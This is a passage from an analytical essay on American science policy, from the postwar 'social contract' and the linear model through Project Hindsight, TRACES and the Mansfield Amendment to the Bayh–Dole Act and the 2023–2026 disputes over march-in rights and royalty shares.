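Douglas and Branch also attribute the value-free ideal, a doctrine in the philosophy of science, to the contract. Under this ideal, scientists should set aside moral and social values when they decide whether the evidence supports a claim, but those values may still influence which questions they study.

The philosopher Richard Rudner had challenged the ideal in 1953. Evidence never proves a claim completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and Rudner argued that this requires a value judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, if approving a poison is 99 times as bad as banning a harmless product, a toxicologist should call a chemical safe only when the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any chance below 50 per cent is low enough, so the same data can justify different verdicts.

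Carl Hempel accepted this for applied science in 1960, but he suggested that in pure research, with no application in view, scientists should consider only how an error would affect the growth of reliable and systematic knowledge. Isaac Levi made a similar distinction two years later. Douglas and Branch point out that this distinction works only if basic researchers are not responsible for what happens when other people rely on their mistakes, and they argue that the social contract provided that exemption. The physicist Percy Bridgman had asked for such an exemption in 1947 because he thought the search for truth was too hard to carry any handicap. An AAAS report of 1975 still divided scientists' duties in much the same way. It listed honesty, sharing work and giving proper credit as duties of basic researchers, and discussed responsibility for social effects under applied science.

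The reasoning is sound, since someone with no responsibility for the consequences of an error has no reason to weigh them, and without the exemption Rudner's argument applies to basic research as well. The historical link is less certain. The distinction between pure and applied science dates from the nineteenth century, so Hempel and Levi could have taken it from older sources. Douglas and Branch themselves say that the value-free ideal played no part in the postwar debates over funding. Not all scientists wanted the exemption, either. At a conference on scientific freedom in Hamburg in 1953, some of the German participants insisted that scientists had to care about the consequences of their work, a view the sociologist Edward Shils dismissed in his account of the meeting.

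A government could also let scientists choose their subjects without excusing them from thinking about the effects of their work. Douglas has argued that researchers, like everyone else, should answer for the effects they can foresee.

### Who believed in the linear model

The linear model was the part of the supposed contract that described what the government would get for its money. The historian David Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, denies that any serious analyst believed it. He says academics invented the model in the 1980s to describe what earlier policymakers had thought. People who worked in the field knew that most of the money went to large projects to develop existing techniques. In 1948 Henry Tizard, in effect the British government's chief scientific adviser, said that the country's industrial recovery depended first on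 applying "what is already known".

Edgerton compares the model to the Haldane Principle, a British rule about the independence of research funding that supposedly dates from 1918. He searched parliamentary debates and the journal *Nature* and found no trace of it before the 1960s, when Conservatives used it to attack Labour's plans. Similarly, people named the American arrangement a social contract and gave it a founding document when they thought it was under threat.

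Benoît Godin's research suggests that the linear model began earlier. He found one version in a 1928 paper by Maurice Holland of the National Research Council, who described industries developing in steps from basic research to commercial products, and another in the economist Rupert Maclaurin's work from the 1940s and 1950s. Statistics later helped to keep the model in use, since governments count their spending under headings that resemble its stages. The NSF also endorsed a sequence of basic research, applied research and development, writing in its second annual report that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress' *innovation is not linear*).

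Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Edgerton's linear model makes three claims: basic research is the main source of new technology, innovation happens in sequence, and the resulting innovations are the main source of economic growth. The NSF passage clearly includes the second claim and comes close to the first, but it does not mention growth. Edgerton may be right that few people held the full model, but an official body published much of it in the early 1950s.

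Both sides can quote Bush. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wrote that new products rest on principles developed "in the purest realms of science". Other passages imply that the benefits of research do not follow automatically. He wrote that science could serve the nation "only as a member of a team", and that some small firms never received any benefit from basic research. He considered special clinics to help such firms use research, asked for changes to tax law, and wanted his foundation to look for better ways of moving results into industry. He also attributed the rapid arrival of penicillin to government coordination of its development.

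Bush thought basic research was necessary for progress, but he did not think it was sufficient. Readers tended to overlook the second point, though a legislator deciding whether to fund basic research needs to know it at least as much as the first. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes writes that as Bush's plan for an agency ran into trouble, people who shared his aims made increasing use of his view of basic science. Many of them came to treat Bush's remark that researchers work "without thought of practical ends" as a definition of basic research.

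### How well the contract fits the record

If officials and scientists followed an unwritten agreement, the record from 1945 to the early 1960s should show that officials monitored research little, let scientists choose their subjects, and provided money without stating its purpose.

The funders did little to monitor the research itself. But Bush had accepted audits, and he wanted his foundation to review the quality of the work periodically and adjust its support. Fountain treated the lack of financial checks at NIH as bad management and showed no sign of knowing about an agreement to do without them.

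Choice by scientists fits the record better. The NSF, the NIH and Piore's office largely let scientists choose, with the loyalty rules as the main exception.

The idea that the government provided money without stated ends fits the history worst, since most federal support for university research came from military and atomic agencies with their own purposes. John Alic, another member of the audience in 2025, pointed out that 15 to 20 agencies fund science according to their missions, and that a physicist studying underwater sound for the navy has a different relationship with the government from one studying high-energy particles.

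Rising budgets and fear of the Soviet Union could have produced the same light oversight without any agreement. A contract explains something more only if the parties felt bound by it when it was inconvenient. There is some evidence that they felt bound to protect freedom of research, since Fountain's committee defended that freedom even while it attacked the accounts. There is very little evidence of a similar commitment on money. Fountain denied any general duty to cover full costs, and Congress could cut an agency's budget every year. In Teich's view, the scientists who later called for a new contract were worried mainly about their funding, where the government had accepted the least obligation.

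## Congress asks what research is for, 1963 to 1979

Fountain had asked where the research money went, and from 1963 other members of Congress began asking what it was for. That year the House set up a subcommittee on science under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, and in December its parent committee signed Congress's first contract with the National Academy of Sciences. Daddario wanted to know how much basic research the country needed and how to divide the money among fields. The National Academy of Sciences (1965) called the matter an "extremely complex and elusive relationship" and replied with a collection of essays rather than a formula.

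### The end of rapid growth

Congress began to ask what research was for once federal spending on it became large. According to Kevles, the federal budget had grown elevenfold since 1940, and federal spending on research and development about two-hundredfold. Fiscal conservatives objected to the cost. Critics on the left objected that scientists paid little attention to poverty, racial inequality and decaying cities, and as the Vietnam War escalated they attacked universities for doing so much military research. By the late 1960s, the two groups had together stopped the growth in research spending.

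Presidents were also losing patience. Lyndon Johnson, who was paying for a war and large social programmes, kept asking his advisers what science had done for "grandma". Richard Nixon preferred technology, such as a supersonic airliner and missile defences, to basic science. The NSF received $495 million for fiscal 1968, 3 per cent more than the year before, which barely kept up with prices. By the mid-1970s federal research and development spending was 20 per cent lower in real terms than in 1967. Guston, in Issues in Science and Technology, refers to "modest deviations from the upward trajectory" of funding, which seems too mild for a fall of that size. But much of the cut fell on the space programme, and health, energy and environmental research gained a larger share of what remained.

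### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and some critics thought it could rely on research that NASA and the NSF were paying for anyway. In July 1965 its director of research ordered a study of how much this spending had improved weapons and what kind of management made research useful. The study's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, wrote the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. An interim version had caused a dispute in 1966.

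Teams of military and civilian specialists examined twenty weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a night-vision scope and the C-141 cargo aircraft. Where possible, they compared each with the equipment it replaced and looked for science or technology the older version lacked. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then traced it back through people and documents to its originator.

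The teams counted what they called research or exploratory development events. An event began with a new idea and ended with the first demonstration that it was feasible. The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found, and did not look for any from before the end of the Second World War.

Project Hindsight classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Undirected science, defined as research outside any programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two events, while 61 per cent of events were aimed at a specific weapon requirement. Isenson also found that the Department of Defense had paid, directly or through defence companies, for about 95 per cent of the new knowledge. Industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same areas, and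 would have produced nearly 40 per cent of the useful ideas if these had been proportional to spending. The comparison favours the department, however, because weapon designers are more likely to use research done with weapons in mind.

Isenson examined a sample of important scientific contributions by people who were not recognised experts. Often the researcher's peers had known about the idea and disagreed about its merit, and the researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. Peer review by a single panel of leading specialists, however fair, might have stopped some of this work.

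Isenson had hoped to calculate the return on research spending, which would have mattered most to Congress, but the study failed to do so. Over 80 per cent of the events had been used in more than one weapon, and each weapon depended on many advances working together, so nobody could find a defensible way to divide the credit. Isenson also warned against treating the results as a verdict on basic science. The transistor, he wrote, could hardly have come from people who wanted a better amplifier but knew nothing of wave mechanics. He thought undirected research was useful mainly through the education of engineers and the handbooks they used, neither of which his method counted as an event.

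### TRACES

The National Science Foundation had an obvious interest in a different answer, and in 1967 it commissioned its own study. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago carried out the work, published as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

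Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES) also worked backwards through key events, but it had no cut-off date, and some events went back to the 1850s. It sorted the events by purpose. Nonmission research sought knowledge without special regard for its application, mission-oriented research sought information for a particular application, and development and application covered prototypes and engineering design. The history of ferrites, for example, started with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, drew on magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, and ended with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

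About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research. Many of these occurred twenty to thirty years before the innovation, and in all five cases the later work originated in nonmission research. A reader comparing these results with Isenson's could conclude that undirected science was behind most innovation or almost none of it.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The usual explanation is the time window. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, points out that mission-oriented research in these histories peaked about ten years before the innovation and nonmission research about thirty. A study that covers only the two decades before an innovation will therefore miss much of the basic research. Isenson's figures support this. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took twenty years or more, as long as the whole period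 he studied. The window was even shorter for some weapons, such as the Bullpup missile, whose development began in 1954, only nine years after the cut-off.

The TRACES figures give a rough idea of how much the length of the window matters. Suppose there are 100 events, 70 of them nonmission research. Because 70 per cent of nonmission events happened at least twenty years before the innovation, a twenty-year window would include only 21 of those 70. It would exclude at most 38 per cent of the other 30 events (the figure for mission-oriented research, assuming that development came no earlier), leaving between 19 and 30. The nonmission share would then fall from 70 per cent to between 41 and 53 per cent. With a ten-year window it would be between 26 and 48 per cent.

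These large reductions still leave the figures far from 0.3 per cent. The window explains only part of the disagreement, and most of the rest must come from the choice of cases and from what each study counted.

Isenson's teams mostly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon. If an old missile and its replacement both relied on Newton's laws and the same electronics, comparing them removed that shared knowledge and left the engineering changes. TRACES studied new inventions only up to their first introduction, so it left out the later engineering that made them cheaper or more reliable. Two of its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are also tools for scientists, so it is not surprising that they originated in science.

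The two studies also categorised research differently. Hindsight treated basic research as directed if it belonged to a mission agency's programme or addressed a problem somebody had set. TRACES classified research by whether its purpose was knowledge or an application. Air force-funded research on electrons in solids might have counted as directed in Hindsight and nonmission in TRACES.

Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis before it was complete. TRACES did appear a year before Isenson's final report, and five hand-picked inventions are a poor sample for calculating a percentage. But Hindsight was not a neutral test of the linear model either, since the Defense Department was also judging its own spending and sampled only military equipment.

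Neither study, even if perfect, could have told Congress how to divide a budget, because both started with successes. Suppose that 70 of 100 useful events came from 1,000 basic projects and the other 30 from 100 directed projects, all costing the same. Basic research would account for most of the successes, but only 7 per cent of basic projects would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of directed ones. A legislator choosing between them would also need to know about the failures. Kostoff notes that sponsors have little interest in examining research that may have failed.

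A better design starts with grants and follows them forward. Project Retrosight did this for 29 heart and stroke research projects in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. SSTI, an American group that tracks innovation policy, reported in 2011 that over 15 to 20 years the clinical projects had more effect on society and the basic projects had more effect on other research. The sample was small and the period was nearly as short as Hindsight's, so the study cannot rule out a larger benefit from the basic projects later. Economists have since tried to estimate the returns to military and directed research with other methods.

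### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat and former history professor, wanted to reduce the military's influence on universities. In 1969 he added a section to the bill authorising military spending for fiscal 1970. The section barred the Defense Department from using the money for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

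The Mansfield Amendment attacked the idea of research money without conditions. Its wording required someone to show a military connection in advance, so scientists and the Defense Department could no longer leave a grant's purpose unsettled. The connection also had to be "apparent," which suggests that a person outside the field should be able to see it. But the case for basic research was that its uses often become apparent only later.

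How much research the rule threatened depended on how officials interpreted it. In Isenson's sample, 39 per cent of the events that later contributed to weapons had not been aimed at a specific system, so officials who read "specific military function" strictly might have refused to fund them. But nearly 95 per cent had responded to some recognised defence need, and all of those might have been funded under a looser reading. The department interpreted the rule fairly generously, and its own review found that only a few per cent of its research projects failed to meet it.

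A year later Congress changed the wording so that a project needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the secretary of defence would decide whether it had one. The requirement survived in this weaker form, although Kevles describes the amendment as dropped at this point. The law on defence research still requires a project to be of potential interest to the department, a condition that nearly all science could meet.

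The amendment nevertheless had effects beyond the cancelled projects. Kevles writes that the Pentagon took it "lastingly to heart". The department handed some of its university facilities to the NSF, including twelve materials research laboratories in 1972. These continued under a civilian sponsor, which was close to what Mansfield had wanted. The amendment also gave programme officers a reason to avoid proposals they might later have to defend, and applicants a reason to describe their work in military terms.

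The size of this chilling effect is hard to judge because budgets were falling at the same time. According to Kevles's figures, the military's share of support for basic research in the late 1980s was about half what it had been in the mid-1950s but about the same as in 1967, so most of the decline happened before Mansfield acted. The amendment may still have changed which subjects the military supported, but it doesn't seem to have permanently reduced the military's share.

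### Applied research at the NSF

Daddario's subcommittee spent several years revising the NSF's charter, and the revision became law in July 1968. In two lasting changes, the new charter let the agency fund applied research, mainly at universities and other nonprofit institutions, and explicitly named the social sciences.

Another provision did more to strengthen Congress's control by ending the permanent authorisation that the 1950 act had given the NSF. Under that act, Congress had only to vote the agency money. From fiscal 1970, according to the National Science Foundation's annual report for 1968, Congress could appropriate only what it had first authorised in a separate law. This gave members a regular bill in which they could debate the agency's work and attach conditions to it. In later decades Congress often authorised several years at once, or funded the agency after an authorisation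 had run out, but it did not restore the permanent authorisation.

The NSF used its new authority most fully in Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), a programme it started in 1971. Officials chose the problems, such as solar energy, earthquake damage, fire and pollution, and then invited proposals to solve them. RANN therefore affected the part of the bargain that scientists valued most, their freedom to choose their own problems. Many of them also feared that it would take money from basic research, but the White House saw it as a reason to give the NSF a larger budget.

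The agency spent nearly $500 million on RANN before dissolving it in 1977 and 1978. Some of its work moved elsewhere, and solar energy went to the new federal energy agency. One small part of RANN, a competition begun in 1977 for research grants to small companies, survived, and in 1982 Congress required other large research agencies to run similar programmes. In the 1940s Kilgore had wanted federal research to help small businesses, so this was a late and partial success for his side. Don K. Price had already remarked in 1965 that Kilgore's "central notions are slipping up on us again".

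### The war on cancer

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Its supporters, led by the health campaigner Mary Lasker, believed that scientists knew enough to defeat the disease if the government organised and paid for the effort, much as it had for the moon landing. The Senate wanted a separate cancer agency. Many scientists opposed this, and the final act kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH but gave it unusual independence. The president appointed its director, and the institute sent its budget request straight to the White House. Its budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to more than $800 million in 1977.

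Congress claimed a larger role in choosing the subject of research by naming a disease. The special budget procedure and the practice of lobbying for research on particular diseases both survived for decades. But the act changed laboratory work much less. Science officials often interpreted practical mandates broadly enough to fund basic research. Kevles gives the example of J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus in San Francisco, who used money from the cancer programme to study how healthy cells turn malignant. They won a Nobel Prize for discovering that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when they malfunction.

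A legislator who had voted for the money expecting a cure within a few years had reason to feel misled. But drugs aimed at the products of genes like those Bishop and Varmus had studied began to reach patients in the late 1990s, a little over twenty years after the two published their discovery in 1976. A study that looked back only as far as Project Hindsight did might have recorded the work as having no practical result. The case shows that a programme with a practical mission can accommodate basic research, though a single success chosen in retrospect is weak evidence of how well the rest of the programme spent its money.

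### Judging individual grants

The other challenges of the 1970s concerned single projects. In 1975 conservative members of Congress attacked *Man: A Course of Study*, a school course developed with NSF money. It taught ten-year-olds about the Netsilik Inuit of northern Canada, including customs such as infanticide, and critics thought it undermined American values. Robert Bauman, a Maryland Republican, responded with an amendment to that year's NSF authorisation bill, which the 1968 law required. The amendment would have made the agency send Congress a list of its proposed grants every thirty days, with a justification for each, and given Congress thirty days to reject any of them.

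The House passed the amendment by 212 votes to 199. The proposal went more directly against the separation of politics and science than any other in these years, because it would have let legislators overrule peer review one project at a time. It would also have been difficult to use, because the NSF made thousands of awards a year and members of Congress had neither the time nor the knowledge to assess them. They would probably have picked out the few with odd titles or unpopular subjects. Negotiators from the House and Senate removed the amendment from the final bill.

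The dispute did lead to a smaller change in peer review. After congressional hearings that summer, the NSF agreed to give applicants the full text of the reviews of their proposals, without the reviewers' names. Applicants could now see why their proposals had failed, and the agency kept the practice.

Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, put pressure on individual projects without new legislation. In March 1975 he gave his first Golden Fleece award, a monthly prize for what he considered wasteful government spending, to the NSF for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Many later awards had nothing to do with research, but the NSF had to take his ridicule seriously because he also chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled its budget.

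Proxmire's awards challenged scientists' right to judge what was worth studying. He was entitled to ask why taxpayers should pay for a project, and peer reviewers may be too ready to assume that whatever interests their field deserves public money. But it is hard to judge a study from its title and the size of its grant. Love and marriage affect most people's lives, and a study of them may be more useful than one whose title only specialists understand. Ridicule also encourages applicants to write duller titles, so the public knows less about what it is paying for.

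One target, the psychologist Ronald Hutchinson, sued Proxmire for defamation after the senator mocked his research. Hutchinson had studied aggression in monkeys, partly by measuring how they clenched their jaws, and NASA and the navy hoped the work would help them choose people for long stays in confined spaces. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional protection for speech in Congress did not cover a senator's press releases and newsletters, and that Hutchinson had not become a public figure by accepting federal grants. Proxmire settled for $10,000 and an apology. He continued giving the awards until 1988, and later members of Congress adopted the same method.

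## The Bayh–Dole Act and research as a source of products, 1980 to 2026

In the late 1970s, some members of Congress worried about federally funded research that had been patented but that no company had turned into a product. The government owned about 28,000 patents, and *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) cites a government estimate that companies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of them. The unused patents looked like an expensive mistake at a time when American firms were losing ground to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones.

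Kilgore and Bush had never settled who should own inventions made with public money, and each agency had its own rules. The Defense Department usually let contractors keep their patents, while NIH made separate agreements with individual universities. In December 1980 Congress replaced these rules with the Bayh–Dole Act, named after Senators Birch Bayh, an Indiana Democrat, and Bob Dole, a Kansas Republican. The Act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the patents on inventions they make with federal money.

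Congress left out large companies because many members still shared Kilgore's objection to giving them patents that taxpayers had paid for. A Senate aide told a reporter that the bill "would never have [had] a chance of passing" if it had included them (quoted in Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan 2018, *Universities*). President Ronald Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983, and Congress quietly endorsed the change a year later.

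### What the 28,000 patents were

The low licensing rate of government-owned patents was the main statistical argument for the Act, but it was a poor one. Eisenberg (1996), in *Public Research and Private Development*, examined where the patents had come from. The government held 28,021 patents in 1976, of which 17,632 (63 per cent) came from the Defense Department. Defence contractors could generally keep any patent they wanted, so these were mostly ones they had not thought worth owning. It is therefore unsurprising that companies had licensed only 282 of them, less than 2 per cent.

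The Department of Health, Education and Welfare was more reluctant to let contractors keep patents, so its collection probably included better ones. It held only 325 patents, of which companies had licensed 75, or 23 per cent. Licence counts also miss companies that used government inventions without a licence, and a 1968 study called it common knowledge that they could.

In a document from the gene-patent case *Association For Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office*, defenders of the Act reply that such critics lack the perspective of the years before 1980. That may be true, but it does not change which patents were counted. The drug industry offered a better argument. NIH had found that companies would not develop promising compounds from its medicinal chemistry programme under rules that limited exclusive rights. Clinical trials are expensive, and without a patent,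 a competitor that had not paid for the trials could sell the same drug.

This argument differs from the usual case for patents, which is that they reward people for inventing things. Here the public has already paid for the invention, and a patent may make it pay again through higher prices. Supporters of the Act answered that turning an invention into a product can cost far more than the original research. This is a good reason to give some companies exclusive rights, but it does not explain why a university should own the patent, since universities do not make products. Universities said that companies would need the inventor's help, and that researchers would be more willing to give it if they and their university earned royalties.

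Eisenberg raised a further difficulty that Congress largely overlooked. One argument for publicly funding research is that knowledge is easy to copy, and that argument weakens as it becomes easier for universities to own and sell their results.

### One invention, step by step

If a chemist at a state university uses an NIH grant to find a compound that blocks a protein, her university's rights depend on a standard clause in the grant. The clause appears in the eCFR under *Standard patent rights clauses*.

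The chemist first describes the compound in writing to the university's technology transfer office, whose staff patent inventions and look for companies to develop them. The office has two months to tell NIH. It then has two years to decide whether the university wants to own the invention, which is called electing title, and another year to apply for a patent. Publication shortens these periods, because American law allows only a year between publishing an invention and applying to patent it. If the chemist publishes on 1 January, the office must apply by the end of the year, and NIH can demand a decision on ownership by early November. If the university declines or misses the deadline, NIH may take ownership.

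A patent on a federally funded invention must state that the government supported the research, but universities do not always comply. Rai and Sampat report in *Accountability in patenting of federally funded research* that academic biomedical patents understate federal funding, so the government may not know about some inventions in which it has rights.

The office next looks for a company to license the patent, with some preference for small businesses. A company that wants the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there, unless NIH waives the requirement. The university shares any royalties with the chemist, though the clause sets no percentage, and spends what remains after expenses on research or education. Universities divide royalties by different formulas, which can change. WARF, the foundation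 that handles patents for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced a new formula in July 2026 to spread the university's share across more laboratories and departments.

The government keeps a free licence to use the invention, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. NIH can also ask once a year how development is going and how much the university has earned. But it cannot disclose the answers outside the government without the university's permission, so a taxpayer may be unable to find out what became of the compound.

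Finally, the government has march-in rights, which let the funding agency order the university or its licensee to license the invention to another company. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. It may do this on any of four grounds:

- Nobody is taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use.
- The owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need.
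- They are not meeting federal requirements for public use.
- They have broken or failed to obtain the agreement on American manufacture.

The regulations define practical use to include making the benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". People have argued for years about whether an unreasonable price breaks that condition, but no court has decided, because no agency has ever used its power to march in. According to the Government Accountability Office's report *Intellectual Property* (2026), agencies have received about a dozen requests to do so, most of them about the prices of drugs and other medical products, and have refused them all.

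### Government laboratories and the dropped repayment clause

The Stevenson–Wydler Technology Innovation Act, also of 1980, applied a similar policy to the government's own laboratories. It made technology transfer part of their job, which meant moving inventions to companies that could use them. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 let these laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies and gave their inventors at least 15 per cent of the royalties.

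The Senate's version of the Bayh–Dole bill also contained a recoupment clause that would have required universities with large profits from an invention to repay some of the government's money. Congress dropped it from the final law. Supporters of the Act say federal agencies rightly concluded that the clause would discourage licensing.

The government does recoup some licensing income from federal laboratories run by universities and other contractors. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, such a laboratory keeps its licensing income, after expenses, up to 5 per cent of its annual budget, and pays the Treasury 15 per cent of anything above that. A laboratory with a budget of $100 million and $9 million in net licensing income would pay 15 per cent of $4 million, or $600,000. Before 2011 the rate was 75 per cent, and the same laboratory would have paid $3 million. A witness told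 the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2007 that Iowa State, and presumably most other universities that ran federal laboratories, would like to pay less.

### University patenting before and after 1980

Universities patent far more than they did in 1980, but the Bayh–Dole Act is only part of the reason. In a 2001 paper, David Mowery, Richard Nelson, Bhaven Sampat and Arvids Ziedonis studied the records of three leading patent holders, the University of California, Stanford and Columbia. California's researchers reported about 140 inventions a year in the late 1970s and nearly 240 a year in the mid-1980s, but the largest yearly increase came before the Act. Biomedical inventions were also growing in importance at California and Stanford before the Act. Columbia, which had patented little before 1980, expanded its patenting much more afterwards.

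Mowery and his colleagues concluded that the Act was one of several causes of the growth in university patenting, along with the growth of biomedical research and court rulings that made more of biotechnology patentable. Their sample of three successful universities was small and unusual, but the timing is evidence against crediting the Act alone. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan likewise found that universities had begun to drop their rules against patenting in the 1970s.

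Norway offers cleaner evidence on a related question. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright. A reform then gave ownership to the universities and left the professors a third of the income, much as in the United States. Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones (2018) compared university researchers with other Norwegians, whom the reform did not affect. They found that the researchers' rates of starting companies and patenting both fell by about half, and that the quality of the companies and patents declined. Bayh–Dole took ownership from the government rather than from professors, so the study cannot show that the Act reduced innovation. But it is strong evidence that having a university office manage inventions does not make up for weakening the inventor's own incentive.

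Most universities do not earn much from patents. In a 2015 survey, universities reported licensing income of $2.5 billion, less than 4 per cent of their $66.6 billion in research spending, and the wealthiest universities received most of it. A few patents can earn a great deal. Columbia earned about $800 million from the Axel patents, on a method of putting foreign genes into cells, and Stanford and the University of California together earned about $255 million from the Cohen–Boyer patents on basic genetic engineering.

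These successes fit poorly with the theory behind the Act, because companies would have used both techniques without patents. Niels Reimers, who designed the Cohen–Boyer licences, described patents of this kind as a tax on later applications. An office that wants revenue also has a reason to claim inventions that companies are already developing. University of California researchers who had cloned the rat insulin gene obtained a patent that also covered human insulin, and the university sued Eli Lilly, which was selling human insulin made with a gene that Genentech had cloned. Winning would have brought the university money without giving patients a new drug, but it lost because its patent described only the rat gene.

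### How advocates count the benefits

Advocates of the Act usually cite much larger numbers. *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026), a fact sheet from AUTM, the association of technology transfer managers, credits academic inventions with up to $1.9 trillion in industrial output and 6.5 million jobs between 1996 and 2020. The totals come from *Economic Contributions of University/Nonprofit Inventions in the United States* (Pressman, Planting and colleagues, 2022), a study for AUTM and a biotechnology trade group.

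Universities told AUTM how much they had received in royalties, but generally not how much their licensees had sold, so Pressman and colleagues estimated sales by assuming a royalty rate. A million dollars in royalties implies $50 million in sales at a rate of 2 per cent, but only $20 million at 5 per cent. They then used a model of the American economy to add the activity of suppliers. Their estimates of output ranged from $631 billion to $1.9 trillion in 2012 dollars, depending on the royalty rate and how much production took place abroad, and the advocates quote the higher figure.

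The job estimates are in person-years, so a job held for ten years counts as ten. Over 25 years, 6.5 million person-years averages 260,000 jobs at any one time, and the low estimate of 2.36 million averages about 94,000.

Some evidence supports the high estimate. In 2011 and 2012, licensees whose sales were known paid average royalties of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, close to the lower assumed rate. The totals also leave out some sales, because more than a third of the institutions that AUTM invited did not answer its 2020 survey. The bigger problem is that the figures assume the new products did no harm by displacing others, and include licensed university inventions regardless of who funded the research. Judging the Act would also require knowing how many of the products would have existed without it, which the figures cannot show.

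The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the law, published new totals in September 2026. According to Palmer, it put output since 1996 at $3.3 trillion, again from self-reported data, and said that the number of patents issued each year on federally supported inventions had grown more than 70-fold since 1980. That growth is hard to reconcile with the 28,000 government patents. Patents then lasted 17 years, so a stock of that size implies about 1,650 new patents a year, and 70 times that would be about 115,000 a year. GAO counted only 129,643 patents disclosing federal support among applications filed in the 25 years from 2000 to 2024. The coalition must have started from a much smaller base, perhaps because the Act introduced the general requirement that patents state federal support.

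### A return that officials could count

Bush had promised that some basic research would prove useful, but could not say how much or when. After 1980 universities could give Congress yearly figures for inventions, licences, start-up companies and royalties. Guston regards technology transfer offices as an incentive for researchers to be productive. The offices also let officials measure productivity without waiting decades or understanding the science.

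But the measure is narrow. It omits a method that a chemist publishes and thousands of laboratories use for free, though it would include the same method if the chemist patented it and charged for it. The count also favours medicine over fields in which companies rely less on patents. GAO cites research finding that firms without patents produce more than half of all product innovations.

Once universities advertised their research as a source of income, politicians had a reason to ask why the public did not receive more of that income. Since 2023, they have sought both lower prices and a share of the money.

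### Prices and march-in rights

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published draft guidance on when agencies should march in. It proposed letting agencies consider a product's price when judging whether the invention was in practical use or whether a health or safety need was unmet, but it did not define an unreasonable price. Two of its eight hypothetical cases, on water purification and respiratory masks, discussed price, but none of the three on drugs did.

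Even so, most of the public debate was about drugs. Petitioners had already asked the government to march in on Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug based on University of California research, which could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. The Department of Health and Human Services refused in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that the proceedings would take too long to be an effective way of lowering the price, given the time left on the patents.

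GAO counted 51,762 comments on the draft, of which 91 per cent were in favour, but all 52 from universities were against it. Many of the universities argued that companies would not license an invention, and investors would not pay to develop it, if an agency might later object to the price. C4IP (2025), a coalition that campaigns for strong patent rights, similarly told the White House science office that federally funded inventions are usually too undeveloped to reach the market without private investment.

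The draft would probably have affected few drugs. An agency can march in only on patents that came from federal funding, and other patents protect most drugs. One study that GAO reviewed found that the Food and Drug Administration approved 883 new drugs from 1985 to 2022. Only 68 of these had any patent that disclosed federal support, and only 18, or 2 per cent of all the drugs, were covered only by such patents. If an agency marched in on one of the other 50, the remaining patents would usually still block a competitor.

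This weakens the case for the draft as a remedy for drug prices, but it also makes some warnings about investment look exaggerated. A large drug company can protect itself with its own patents. The risk is greater for a start-up whose only patent comes from a university, and the guidance would have covered every industry. Because no agency has used the power, nobody can measure its effect on investors. By December 2025 NIST had no date for finishing the guidance, because agencies disagreed and the new administration was reconsidering its policy.

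### A share of the income

Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted money rather than lower prices, and said in September 2025 that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents based on federal research. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that NIST soon issued a funding notice under which recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue. Lutnick had also written to Harvard in August to begin march-in proceedings, accusing the university of missing deadlines, neglecting American industry and failing to put inventions to use. These accusations are closer to the wording of the Act than complaints about price are. But the letter came during a wider campaign against Harvard, so it is hard to treat it simply as enforcement of patent rules.

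Lutnick suggested that with a 50 per cent share "our social security system will be paid for" and the country would stop running $2 trillion deficits. The sums are far too small. Half of the $2.5 billion that universities reported in 2015 would be $1.25 billion before expenses, or about 0.06 per cent of such a deficit. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation replied that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as it would from half of university royalties. Some of those taxes would exist without the patents, but he is right that the public gets most of its financial return from taxes on companies and workers rather than from licences.

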